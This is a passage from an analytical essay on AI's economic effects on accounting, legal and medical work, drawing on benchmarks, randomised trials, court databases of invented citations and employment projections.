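Errors can compound because AI uses past entries as a guide. If it files a software subscription under the wrong heading in January, it may repeat the mistake every month until December. Penrose's result is closer to the second and third rows than to the first, which suggests that the mistakes were systematic or led to further mistakes.

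The problem remains even when accuracy on each entry is very high. A company with 500 transactions a month and 99.9% accuracy has a 61% chance of a month without errors, but only about a 1 in 400 chance of a year without any. Most of those errors would be trivial, but someone has to look for the ones that aren't. The last row of the table shows how much even an imperfect monthly check helps.

### What 2026 models can do

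Models have improved a lot at coding transactions. In a 2025 test by Digits, an accounting software company, no general-purpose model got more than 70% right. In 2026, Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* tested models on 2,000 transactions. The best model got 81% right, or 87% with extra tools and instructions, and five models beat the outsourced accountants who did the same work. Digits has an interest in the results because it sells a rival system, which it scored at 97.8%. But if the comparison is fair, the outsourced accountants got more than 19% wrong, and firms pay for work like theirs, as one would expect from premise 3.

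At 81% accuracy, AI is far above the break-even point for coding transactions. The median American bookkeeping clerk earns $24.36 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so a transaction that takes a minute to code costs about 41 cents. If the clerk instead spends ten seconds checking each transaction AI has coded and recodes the 19% that are wrong, the average cost is about 15 cents, plus a little for computing. AI would save money at any accuracy above about 17%, provided the clerk notices the errors. Some errors are hard to notice without knowing the business. An Uber ride, for example, could be staff travel or part of the cost of serving a customer.

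Longer tasks are much harder for AI. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested models on month-end work for ten invented companies. A typical task requires the model to find and read seven or eight files, and experts wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. By November Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 71.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, although the test by then had 100 tasks instead of 160.

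The models are less reliable than these averages suggest. In July, no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts, and the best got only 21.5% completely right at least once. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that in the newer results, the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. These scores understate what AI can do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks on which three leading models had done badly. But the test covers each company at a single month-end, so it can't show whether errors build up over a year, as they did in AccountingBench.

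Accounts can balance and still be wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 missed such an error when checking how a law firm recorded the costs it paid on clients' behalf. The ledger of these advances and the matching account in the general ledger both showed zero, and the model reported that they agreed. But both were missing $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees, which the firm had wrongly recorded as an expense. The model found the bills but never opened the document that settled how to treat them. A reviewer who checked only that the totals matched would have approved the work.

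Such mistakes are typical of the best models. In a sample of low-scoring attempts by the top three, between 59% and 79% of the failures came from faulty reasoning, and none from misusing the software. Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

The price of the AI is a minor obstacle here. With a limit of $50 a task, Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 and Muse Spark $5.25, and their scores were within four points of each other. At the 2024 median pay for American accountants, $39.27 an hour, Muse Spark's draft pays for itself if it saves an accountant more than eight minutes. The time saved depends on how long the accountant needs to find an error like the missing $23,500.

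Tests by DualEntry, another software company, show a similar split. Its *Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark* reports that in April models scored above 90% on structured tasks and 50% to 62% on complex workflows. In August the best of 42 models got 84.2% of 101 tasks right, according to Abaza (2026) in *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)*. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 72.3%, below the 80.2% of its older Opus 4.6, so a firm that switches to each new model without testing it could end up with more errors in its books.

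### Earlier software and offshoring

Software had been automating accounting for decades before language models arrived, and the older methods are still hard to beat on some tasks. In Brazilian tests, Theodoro and Theodoro compared AI agents with a conventional program that applies fixed rules to text read from scanned documents. On clean documents, the program's missed errors and false alarms had an expected cost of R$108 per company, compared with R$5,699 for the best agent. The gap narrowed on blurred scans, to R$4,937 against R$5,986, because the program could no longer read the pages properly. In a later round, AI transcribed each page and the rules did the audit. Letting an AI agent add its own findings raised the cost for 54 of 60 companies and lowered it for none. The results are exploratory, and the later round failed one of the study's own quality checks, but they suggest that AI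 may contribute most to routine checking by supplying older software with readable data.

Attempts to automate whole sets of books have a poor record. The start-up Bench combined bookkeepers with software engineers who were supposed to automate each client's work. It raised $100 million and won nearly 40,000 customers, but shut its platform in December 2024 after 13 years, having decided that the job was too hard. ScaleFactor, which had also raised $100 million, closed several years earlier. Public Accountant recounts that Forbes alleged ScaleFactor had passed off the work of low-cost Filipino bookkeepers as AI.

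AI also competes with cheap labour abroad. Suppose an accountant who earns $40 an hour checks the AI's work. Compared with an American clerk who earns $24.36 an hour, AI saves money if it needs less than about 37 minutes of extra checking for each hour of the clerk's work. Compared with an offshore clerk who charges $8 an hour, the limit is 12 minutes. A firm that has already moved its bookkeeping abroad therefore has less to gain from AI, and some of the work that AI takes over will be work now done in Manila rather than Ohio.

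Offshoring and AI both reduce the number of bookkeeping clerks employed in the United States, but offshoring moves the work to people in other countries, while AI reduces the total hours people spend on it. A fall in American bookkeeping jobs alone therefore can't show how much of the loss is due to AI.

### Jobs, trainees and audit fees

The United States had 1,532,400 bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects that number to fall by about 8,600 a year until 2035. It attributes the decline to AI and other software. Employers could make the whole cut without dismissing anyone, because the Bureau still expects 144,100 openings a year as clerks retire or change occupation.

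The same agency counted 1,579,800 accountants and auditors in 2024 and projected 72,800 more by 2034. It expects AI to automate some of their routine tasks without reducing overall demand, because a growing economy and complicated tax rules create more work. With the projected loss of 85,600 clerks, the combined workforce would shrink only slightly but shift towards people with degrees. The median clerk earned $50,670 in 2025 and the median accountant $83,680.

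Recruitment at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) looks weaker than in those projections. In September 2025 PwC's British firm planned to cut 200 entry-level jobs (Mousicos, 2025, *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development*). In August 2026 the head of PwC's American firm said the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*). The large firms are also restructuring their graduate programmes around AI (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*).

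AI may not be the main cause, though. *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) blames a "sugar rush" of business during the pandemic that gave the firms false hope of double-digit growth. That explains KPMG's cuts at least as well as AI does. KPMG told British staff that it needed to "right-size" capacity, and the 200 jobs it was cutting included roles working on AI (The Irish Times, *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI*, 2026). In October PwC's British chief executive said he expected the hiring of young people across professional services to "push back up" (Harris-Davison, *PwC chief*, 2026). If he is right, part of the fall was a normal downturn. Many of the lost jobs were in consulting, so they are weak evidence about accounting.

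A shortage of qualified accountants could hide displacement, because a firm that can't fill a post may give the work to AI without anyone losing a job. Scarcity also raises pay, which makes more tasks worth automating. Vault reports that American enrolment recently grew in undergraduate accounting courses but fell 2.8% in graduate ones, to 25,472 students. The graduate figure matters because a CPA licence normally takes 30 more credit hours than a bachelor's degree, and many people earn them in a master's programme.

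Audit fees are a poor guide to job displacement from AI. A client whose auditor uses AI to test transactions can reasonably ask to pay less, but a lower fee creates little new work because few companies want more than the one audit the law requires. If the audit firm refuses and keeps the saving, its staff lose the same hours of work. Fees can also fall because firms are competing harder for clients or have moved work abroad.

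### Which tasks have crossed the threshold

Coding transactions has crossed the cost threshold, at least where someone reviews the results. Matching records during reconciliation has crossed it too, though ordinary software did much of that work before language models existed. Explaining discrepancies and preparing the close have probably crossed it in firms where an accountant would review a junior's version anyway, but they haven't for a shop owner who would have to trust the result.

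Simple tax returns crossed the cost threshold years ago, when people began to use tax software instead of paying a preparer. Accounting Today's *What AI will do for you in 2026* quotes a practitioner who had seen a surge in adverts urging owners to sell small tax practices to technology companies that plan to automate the work entirely. The adverts suggest that these companies expect automation to be profitable, but they are not evidence that it will be. Advice is the hardest task to judge against the threshold, because clients can get it from a chatbot for almost nothing and may never learn what a wrong answer cost them.

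An audit opinion still needs an auditor who takes responsibility for it, and reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission still need a CPA. The official figures give no sign that this licensed work has shrunk, though they count licensed and unlicensed accountants together. A cut in trainee recruitment would also take time to show up. If trainees need three years to qualify, a firm that halves its recruitment this year will have just as many newly qualified accountants next year and the year after.

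## Law

Law came fourth of five in the predicted order, mainly because a named lawyer is responsible for much of the work and a mistake can cost the client far more than the fee. These obstacles are weaker outside the courtroom, where lawyers do much of their work. The main kinds of legal work also differ in how well an ordinary client can judge them.

| Work | What the client can judge | How an error comes to light |
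| --- | --- | --- |
| Document review (finding the relevant files among thousands) | Very little without rereading the files | Someone rereads a sample, or the other side finds what the reviewer missed |
| Research | Whether a cited case exists, but not whether a more important one is missing | A judge or opponent looks up the law |
| Contract drafting | Whether the price and dates are right, but not whether a clause will hold up | A dispute, perhaps years later |
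| Advice | Whether it is clear and prompt | Often it never does |
| Court work | Who won, but not whether a better lawyer would have done better | The judge and the opponent look for errors straight away |

For individuals, then, most legal work is a credence good, meaning that they cannot judge its quality even after buying it. They may accept an AI-drafted contract because it looks like a contract. A large company employs lawyers who can judge all five kinds of legal work, and they will accept such a contract only if correcting it takes less time than the alternatives.

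### Trials with law students

Three randomised trials, all co-authored by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota, measured how much AI helps law students with work that firms give to junior lawyers. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 60 students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo, with or without GPT-4. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), 127 students each did six tasks: two unaided, two with OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers.

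In the newest trial, from 2026, about 100 students wrote a memo summarising the law from a set of sources, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. One group used AI, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* identifies as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The detailed figures for the 2025 trial come from an early draft, as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025).

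| Trial and AI | Time saved | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024, GPT-4 | 12% to 32% | Between 0.07 points worse and 0.24 better on a four-point scale |
| 2025, o1-preview | 12% to 28% on five of six tasks | 10% to 28% better on four of six |
| 2025, Vincent AI | 14% to 37% on five of six tasks | Up to 15% better |
| 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Some, on the first memo | 50% to 70% better on the first memo |

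The GPT-4 results correspond to a *v* of 0.68 to 0.88 in Esposito and Zhang's adoption rule, so most of the human time remained. That is still better than the *v* of 1.2 for freelancers who handed AI a whole task.

The published version of the 2025 trial reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks. The larger gains must come partly from better work, because finishing in 37% less time raises output per hour by only 59%. A buyer who was satisfied with the old quality benefits only from the saved time.

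The improvements were also mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. A client can see those qualities but usually can't see whether the work is accurate, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The students' work contained 11 invented items with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI. Needham (2025) notes in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that Vincent's figure was about the same as for unaided students.

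In the 2026 trial, all the students later used AI to revise a second memo. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). If practising lawyers behave the same way, AI helps a firm's highest-paid lawyers least.

All three trials used students, and the models are now old. AI may help more where it directs people to the evidence than where it writes for them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a randomised trial, reviewers checked debt cases that the lender could win because the borrower never responded. An AI system that highlighted and cited the relevant passages made them faster and more accurate. The paper also cites an earlier trial with 206 law students, in which highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured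 loss of quality, while AI summaries alone saved no time.

### AI against lawyers

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, compared legal AI tools with lawyers who didn't know they were part of a study. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First of Its Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that the tools beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them, and worked 6 to 80 times faster. The best tool, Harvey, scored 94.8% on document questions. Lawyers did better at marking up contracts and researching company filings. On the filings research, they scored 70.1%, while the only AI tool to take part scored 55.2%.

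Vals AI's *VLAIR* includes a second test, on 200 legal research questions. Three specialist tools and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78%, while the lawyers scored 69%. The AI products did better on three-quarters of the questions, but the lawyers led on four of the ten question types and had fewer answers that scored zero. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers, which may have lost them points for completeness that a client wouldn't miss. Companies could withdraw their products before publication, so the results may overstate how well AI performs.

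ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist tools, although its sources were weaker. This threatens companies that charge lawyers for access to legal information. In February 2026, after Anthropic released a legal add-on for its Claude Cowork assistant, shares in Thomson Reuters fell by about 16% in a day, RELX by about 14% and Wolters Kluwer by about 13%. The falls show only that investors expected publishers to lose sales, which is not evidence that lawyers will lose work.

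AI scores much lower if an answer has to be completely right. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also from Vals AI, tested 13 models on 413 research questions written by practising lawyers. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and its sources were genuine. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a pass rate of 42.9% at a cost of $2.97 per question. With partial credit it would have scored 85.4%. The average pass rate across all models was 44.2% in health law and 14.9% in family law.

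Nobody gave lawyers the same questions, so 42.9% doesn't show that AI is worse than they are. That accuracy may still be enough to save money. Suppose a lawyer paid $150 an hour takes two hours to answer such a question. If checking AI's answer takes 30 minutes, AI has to be right about 26% of the time to break even. If checking takes 90 minutes, AI has to be right about 76% of the time. The longer check is more realistic when the likely error is a missing case, because the lawyer has to search for cases the answer left out.

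Whole assignments are even harder for AI. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that in October 2026 the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of work on client matters. They work for micro1, which publishes its own legal AI tests.

In a May 2026 study, 16 contract law professors compared short AI answers to student-style questions with answers by other professors, without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI's answers in about three-quarters of 2,918 comparisons, Boston reports in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*. Legal advice also requires finding out what the client hasn't mentioned, which the study didn't test.

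### Invented citations

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American decisions and lawyers for 587. The number involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

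Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that Charlotin's database held 712 cases in late December 2025, and by early May 2026 it held 1,398. The database has grown by about five cases a day all year, without speeding up. If lawyers are using AI more, the share of AI-assisted filings that contain fabrications may have fallen, but nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many fabrications go unnoticed.

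Many courts only issue a warning. By Vaquill's count, 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers list a sum of money, some of it for the other side's legal fees. The median is $3,000 and the largest is $110,204. In another count, which overlaps with this one, 116 entries list a professional sanction.

Checking that ten cited cases exist takes half an hour at three minutes each, which costs $75 for a lawyer on $150 an hour. A lawyer who considered only a $3,000 penalty would save money on average by skipping the check if the chance of that penalty was below 2.5% per filing. A Colorado lawyer, who had also falsely blamed an intern, served 90 days of suspension. That would cost someone who earns $150,000 a year about $37,000, so the check would be worthwhile if the risk of such a suspension was above 0.2% per filing.

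When court filings contain AI errors, clients can lose more than their lawyers do. A federal judge in New York ended a case over one lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). ChatGPT generated false police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*).

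These cases are better evidence that lawyers skip easy checks than that AI's work isn't worth checking. They fit Huang and colleagues' model of employees who delegate without checking. Lawyers who use specialist tools still need to check the output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a finding that leading legal research tools gave invented material in 17% to 33% of their answers, though that study dates from 2025.

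Invented cases are also only a small part of AI's legal errors. On Legal Research Bench, about 73% of all answers failed, but only 4.3% failed purely because of a bad source. Most of the other failed answers lacked a rule, a case or the right conclusion. An opponent in court has a strong reason to look for such errors, but nobody has the same reason to look for them in a contract until the parties have a dispute. Charlotin's database therefore can't show whether AI is adequate for the larger part of legal work that never reaches a judge.

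### Licences, liability and hourly billing

American states forbid people from practising law for others without a licence, and most don't let non-lawyers own law firms. Individuals may represent themselves, though, and can prepare their case with a chatbot. Companies generally have to appear through a lawyer in federal court. In England the law reserves only a few activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, and anyone may give general legal advice.

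A lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it, whatever tool produced it. This sets a minimum review cost that better AI doesn't remove. Some clients also forbid their law firms to use AI on certain matters. Zhang and colleagues expect such bans mainly when the stakes are high.

Regulators have started to loosen the rules. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021, and in 2025 it licensed one owned by the accounting firm KPMG. The same year, the Solicitors Regulation Authority in England approved Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. Garfield charges £2 for a reminder letter. The client has to approve each step, the AI may not suggest case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work. Co-founder Philip Young planned to check everything at first and later only a sample.

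Garfield therefore kept the licence but removed most of the human work behind it. Little of that work was anyone's job before, because the winner of a small claim in England usually can't recover a lawyer's fee, so hiring a solicitor to chase a £500 debt rarely made sense.

Hourly billing gives ordinary firms a reason not to adopt AI. Suppose a firm charges $400 an hour for a contract that takes ten hours. If AI cuts the work to six hours, the bill falls from $4,000 to $2,400, while the lawyers' salaries stay the same. The firm recovers the lost $1,600 only if it can sell the other four hours to someone else. With a fixed fee of $4,000, it would keep the whole saving. Hourly billing is therefore an exception to premise 1, since the firm that chooses the method earns less by choosing the cheaper one.

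Clients can object by taking their business elsewhere. LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026) reports that AT&T is already cutting the number of firms it uses. But the largest American firms don't seem to be under pressure. Zhang and colleagues found that these firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues argue that price-sensitive work moves to cheaper firms, leaving the expensive ones with clients who care less about price. The average rate can then rise even if no client pays more. If a firm sells 600 hours at $1,000 and 400 at $500, it averages $800 an hour. If half the $500 work leaves, the average rises to $875. But revenue falls in this example, so the 13% growth must also have come from higher rates or more of the expensive work. Demand did grow faster at cheaper firms, but much of the shift began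 before generative AI. Companies haven't brought the work in-house either. The share of privately employed American lawyers working outside the legal industry was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024.

### Junior and support jobs

The clearest decline is among people without a licence. *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports that British vacancies for paralegals fell by more than 60% between 2023 and mid-2026, while the number of qualified solicitors kept growing. Premise 5 predicts this pattern. But British vacancies overall also fell over those years, and the number of solicitors responds slowly to demand because they take years to qualify.

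Law firms have also cut support staff. Winter (2026), in *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*, lists similar moves at Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP. Clifford Chance and Baker McKenzie gave AI as one of their reasons. Clifford Chance also pointed to work moving to its offices in Poland and India, so some of that work went to lower-paid staff.

Few firms have blamed AI for hiring fewer lawyers. MinterEllison was the first major Australian firm to do so, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). Neely's *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes* (2026) describes AI as only part of the firm's reason. Other firms are changing whom they hire and what juniors do. LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) reports that Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts in September. Ropes & Gray's 400 hours of AI training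 are about a fifth of the 1,900 hours a large firm typically expects from a junior lawyer each year.

The 2026 student trial is somewhat reassuring about training. Students who had used AI for the first memo did better on the next one, which everyone wrote without AI. Schwarcz thinks they had understood the law better. The trial took only a few hours, however, so it can't show what happens to someone who relies on AI for five years. Its findings also don't help graduates whom no firm hires.

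### People who buy no legal help

The strongest argument for growth is that much legal need goes unmet. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that low-income Americans got no legal help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. AI could be useful to people who would otherwise have no help, even if it isn't as good as a lawyer.

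Zhang and colleagues model a person who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the claim. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person without one wins 50% of the time and puts in effort worth $2,000. The table shows which claims are worth pursuing, and how, before and after AI cuts that effort to $500.

| | Drop the claim | Go to court alone | Hire a lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
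| Before AI | Under $4,000 | $4,000 to $10,000 | Over $10,000 |
| AI helps the client | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $15,000 | Over $15,000 |
| AI also halves the lawyer's fee | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to about $6,700 | Over about $6,700 |

When AI helps only the client, claims between $1,000 and $4,000 reach court for the first time, which takes no work from lawyers, but lawyers lose the claims between $10,000 and $15,000. If AI also makes lawyers cheaper, they win those claims back and gain smaller ones. But if the fee halves because the work takes half the hours, lawyers need twice as many clients as before AI to work the same hours. The case for growth is therefore much stronger for clients than for the profession.

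Americans seem to be representing themselves in court more often. Among federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, the share with a self-represented party reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025, after nearly two decades between 9.5% and 12.1%. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts, reasoning that AI should affect prisoners less because they can't easily use it. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the non-prisoner cases than in the prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points more after adjusting for an earlier trend. The rise was especially large in several kinds of case that need a lot of drafting.

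The court data don't record who used AI or who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Adjusted for inflation, household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, so people going to court without a lawyer haven't caused a broad fall in paid legal work. They may create some of that work, since a company sued by someone who would once have dropped the claim has to pay a lawyer to respond.

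However, acting on bad AI advice can be worse than doing nothing. The model treats a dropped claim as worth zero and assumes that AI doesn't change the chance of winning. A tenant who withholds rent because a chatbot invented a right to do so could lose a home they would otherwise have kept.

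## Medicine

Medicine is the hardest case for anyone who predicts job losses from AI's abilities alone. The best models often beat doctors on benchmarks, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) note in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, yet few doctors have lost work to AI. Medicine also came last in the predicted order, mainly because errors can kill and the law reserves most medical decisions for licensed people.

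### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, though The New Republic also quotes him as saying it might take ten.

The ten years have passed, and radiologists are doing well. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites data from the job site Indeed showing more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The American College of Radiology projects that the workforce will grow until 2055, according to OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will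 Not Be With You Soon*.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training. The advice follows from the prediction only if reading scans is a radiologist's whole job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, guide biopsies and discuss findings with other doctors. On the O-ring account of jobs, these tasks can become more valuable when AI takes over the reading. Hinton later told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

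AI saves radiologists time. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped develop, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). For someone who earns $571,000 for 2,000 hours a year, that time is worth $71 to $143, so the tool could be quite expensive and still pay for itself.

Growing demand can absorb savings like these. Suppose reading takes up 60% of radiologists' time and AI cuts reading time by 20%. The same patients then need 12% fewer hours, so the number of patients has to rise by about 14% to keep total hours the same. At 3% growth a year, that takes a little over four years.

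The radiology experts CNN interviewed attribute the growing demand for radiologists to an ageing population and doctors' increasing use of imaging, not to cheaper scans. Premise 4 is about the demand that lower prices create, so the record of radiologists is weak evidence against it. Without AI, hospitals might have needed even more radiologists.

Liability also keeps radiologists in their jobs. The doctor who signs a report is responsible for missed findings, and a hospital that let AI sign would have to accept that liability itself or find a supplier willing to accept it.

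### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The clearest evidence that AI can take over radiologists' work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each scan a risk score, and that high-risk scans went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The AI also helped the radiologists interpret the scans.

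According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The other figures below are derived from these and don't account for the meetings at which radiologists settle disagreements.

| | Double reading | With AI support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
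| Readings per 1,000 women | 2,000 | 1,120 |
| Readings per cancer found | 400 | 175 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some of them might never have caused harm. The final analysis therefore compared the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that radiologists missed. The AI group had 12% fewer. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI made things worse, and it did not. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose by 6.7 percentage points, while specificity stayed at 98.5%.

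MASAI's 44% cut in readings means about 12% of the scans still had two readers. If a radiologist has to read every scan at least once, the cut can't exceed 50%, so even perfect AI would add little to MASAI's saving. A larger cut would require letting AI clear some scans without a radiologist. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, MASAI's method would save no readings.

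The saving reduces hours of work but does not necessarily remove posts. In a clinic where five radiologists each spend a fifth of the week on screening, a 44% cut in that time frees less than half a post, spread over five people. The clinic will probably use the time for other patients. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports a shortage of radiologists in screening programmes, which makes this more likely.

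Those programmes are also expanding. Recent guidelines recommend screening women from 40 or 45 up to 74, where many programmes used to invite those from 50 to 69. If the number of women is the same at every age, starting at 40 means 75% more scans. With MASAI's method, the total number of readings would still be 98% of what it was before the expansion. Nobody would lose a job, but programmes would no longer have to recruit for the extra reading. This is an inference, because MASAI measured readings and not employment.

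Other programmes could use similar software without displacing anyone. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. Scans it flagged as suspicious went to a panel even if both radiologists had cleared them, which added to the radiologists' work.

### AI advice for health workers

In Kenya, most patients at an ordinary clinic see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and an internship. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, gave some of its officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. The tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to open a red alert before continuing, but they can ignore the advice. One clinician told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), that without the tool she would have sent home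 a child whose condition a specialist later confirmed.

Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had AI. But 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

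A randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed in 2025. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of those in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Both differences could be due to chance. Officers who had the tool wrote clearly better notes.

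The AI cost four cents per patient. The trial's best estimate is that it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, at a cost of $8 each, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000. Even if the tool is good value, it displaced no work, since the median visit took 11 minutes in both groups.

Officers often disregarded good advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed fewer than 20% of them in full.

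In Nigeria, health workers struggled to tell good AI advice from bad. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each patient and revise it after AI feedback. A doctor then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

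Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the plans made with AI, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. In the Kenyan studies, too, the notes were better but patients fared much the same. A health ministry that judged AI by the notes would overrate it, just as clients overrate legal work that looks professional.

The Nigerian results count against Autor's hope that AI will extend the expertise of less-trained workers, at least for the AI of early 2025. The AI had only the health worker's notes, which was part of the difficulty, but its advice improved only a little when it received the symptoms the doctor had recorded. Today's models are much stronger and might do better.

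### Notes, transcription and coding

AI note-taking tools listen to an appointment and draft the record. In a 2025 trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or no tool. Nabla cut the time spent on each note by about 10% compared with no tool, while DAX made no significant difference. A smaller randomised trial at the University of Wisconsin found that AI note-taking saved roughly half an hour a day and reduced burnout.

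If a doctor spends two hours a day on notes, an AI tool that drafts them and cuts that time by 10% saves 12 minutes, barely enough for another appointment. The doctor still has to read, correct and sign each draft. The tool may make the job more bearable, but it hardly changes how many doctors a clinic needs.

Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' notes, have fared much worse. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 105,000 of them in 2008 and expected the number to grow by 11% over the next decade. By 2016 there were fewer than 60,000. Speech recognition was one of the causes, along with electronic records and cheaper labour abroad. Speech recognition software made many mistakes, but a doctor who had just dictated a sentence could correct a wrong word in seconds, and no law required a licensed person to type it. As in translation, technology that was worse than a professional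 took away much of the work years before ChatGPT.

Medical coders, who turn patients' records into billing codes for insurers, should be vulnerable for similar reasons. They need no medical licence, and software can reject a code that doesn't exist or doesn't match the patient's age or sex. A valid code for a treatment the patient never had is harder to catch, and the hospital may have to repay the insurer.

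Yet the Bureau projects that from 2024 to 2034 the number of transcriptionists will fall by about 5%, while the number of medical records specialists, the group that includes coders, will grow by about 7%. An ageing population produces more bills to code. The forecast may be too optimistic about coders, since it assumes that technological change won't speed up. If it proves right, an occupation won't necessarily shrink just because its work is cheap to check and requires no licence.

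### Utah's prescription pilots

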